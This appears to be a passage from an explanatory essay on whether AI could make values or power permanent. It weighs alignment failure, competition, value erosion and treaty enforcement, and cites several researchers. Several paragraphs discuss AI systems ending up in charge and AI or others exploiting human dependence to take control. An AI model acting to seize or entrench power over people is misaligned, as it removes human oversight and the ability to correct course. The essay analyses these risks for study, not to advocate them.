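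MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and each is equally likely today. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 could put the odds at about 79 to 21 in favour of one outcome or the other, so the future would be much more predictable but far from settled.

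He attributes most of this fall to events other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. The figure is his own judgement rather than a calculation, and it depends on his view that AGI will probably arrive this century and lead to explosive technological progress. It covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it isn't a one-in-three chance of permanent disaster.

### Why lock-in might not happen

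Alignment may never be precise enough to keep an AI system loyal for a million years. A method that worked for 50 years could be a great success and still fail long before then. Copies of the system that share a flaw could also all make the same mistake, and a majority vote among them wouldn't correct it.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a ruler could preserve chosen values exactly. It is less reassuring about human control, because Finnveden and colleagues expect that failed alignment would more likely end with AI systems in charge than with ordinary human politics. Those systems' goals might keep changing without people ever regaining power.

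Power may also stay divided. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than to remove the other causes of change. Even a government with complete control at home could face attack from abroad. He suggests competition might end if one country gained a huge lead, if the major powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. He is "far from confident" in this reasoning.

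Rival countries might use AI to enforce a permanent treaty, but each would have to trust that the machines enforcing it weren't rigged. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants wrote software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked correct but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the enforcement machines did work, a treaty could bind both countries even after both regretted it.

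Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals its founders could not later revise. But many rulers have tried to suppress rival beliefs for good. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

People with good intentions might want some things to be permanent too, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

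If everyone would reach similar values after enough reflection, it would matter less who gained power first. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives three reasons this might happen. Many moral disagreements may really be about facts, there may be moral truths that people can discover, or people's values may become similar once they have thought them through. None of these is certain, and all of them require people to keep reflecting. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely to do so, since nobody could make him listen to an opposing argument.

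Competition might keep changing even an order that everyone wanted to preserve. Assadi worries about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Like Dafoe, he uses farming as a precedent. He rejects Diamond's description of farming as a mistake, on the grounds that nobody chose it for humanity.

Assadi thinks that three conditions could each prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a defensive advantage large enough for groups to ignore their rivals. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of no world government. If there is none, there is a 60 percent chance that countries will also fail to cooperate, and if they fail, a 60 percent chance that no one will have a strong defensive advantage. The chance that all three are missing is

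0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

If competition always wins when all three conditions are missing, and humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first, this is the minimum chance of an evolutionary future. The percentages are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't argue for particular ones. He argues that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the three conditions to dismiss the danger.

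### Permanence without a ruler

The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent doesn't directly apply to a gradual loss of human influence. In a dictatorship run by loyal AI systems, those systems look for changes and reverse them. In a gradual loss of influence, nobody may have planned the result or want to preserve it, so for the loss to be permanent, something else has to keep people from regaining influence.

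Competition could make a bad outcome permanent. Companies might leave important decisions to AI systems because any company that stopped alone would lose business, just as a shopkeeper who alone closed on Sundays would. This could last as long as AI systems made better business decisions than people. But a new technology might change which choice was profitable, as the Industrial Revolution transformed farming societies. Assadi therefore thinks competition could keep the same practices in place indefinitely if technology eventually stopped changing. Karnofsky describes a future in which competition fills the galaxy with beings that do little except work and acquire resources.

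The competitors' values could also change. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy themselves and adapt to their work. Those that cared about anything besides their work might gradually lose out. If the survivors' descendants later gained the power to end the competition, they might no longer want what their ancestors had valued. Dafoe's term for this kind of loss is "value erosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests an extreme case, in which digital minds could stop being conscious if consciousness gave them no economic advantage.

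A slide could also end with a ruler, if people became dependent on AI systems and then a company, a government or the systems themselves used that dependence to take control. The argument that a dictatorship could be permanent would apply only from that point on, not to the slide before it. If people died out during the slide, their loss of influence would be permanent whether or not anyone ruled afterwards.

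Competition without a ruler might in some ways be easier to escape than a dictatorship, because nobody would be trying to block every way out. But no single competitor can end the race by changing its mind, while a dictator can choose to give up power. A world government could end the race, but it might also become the dominant power that a permanent dictatorship requires. Partly for this reason, Assadi suggests that agreements between countries may be a more promising way to limit competition.
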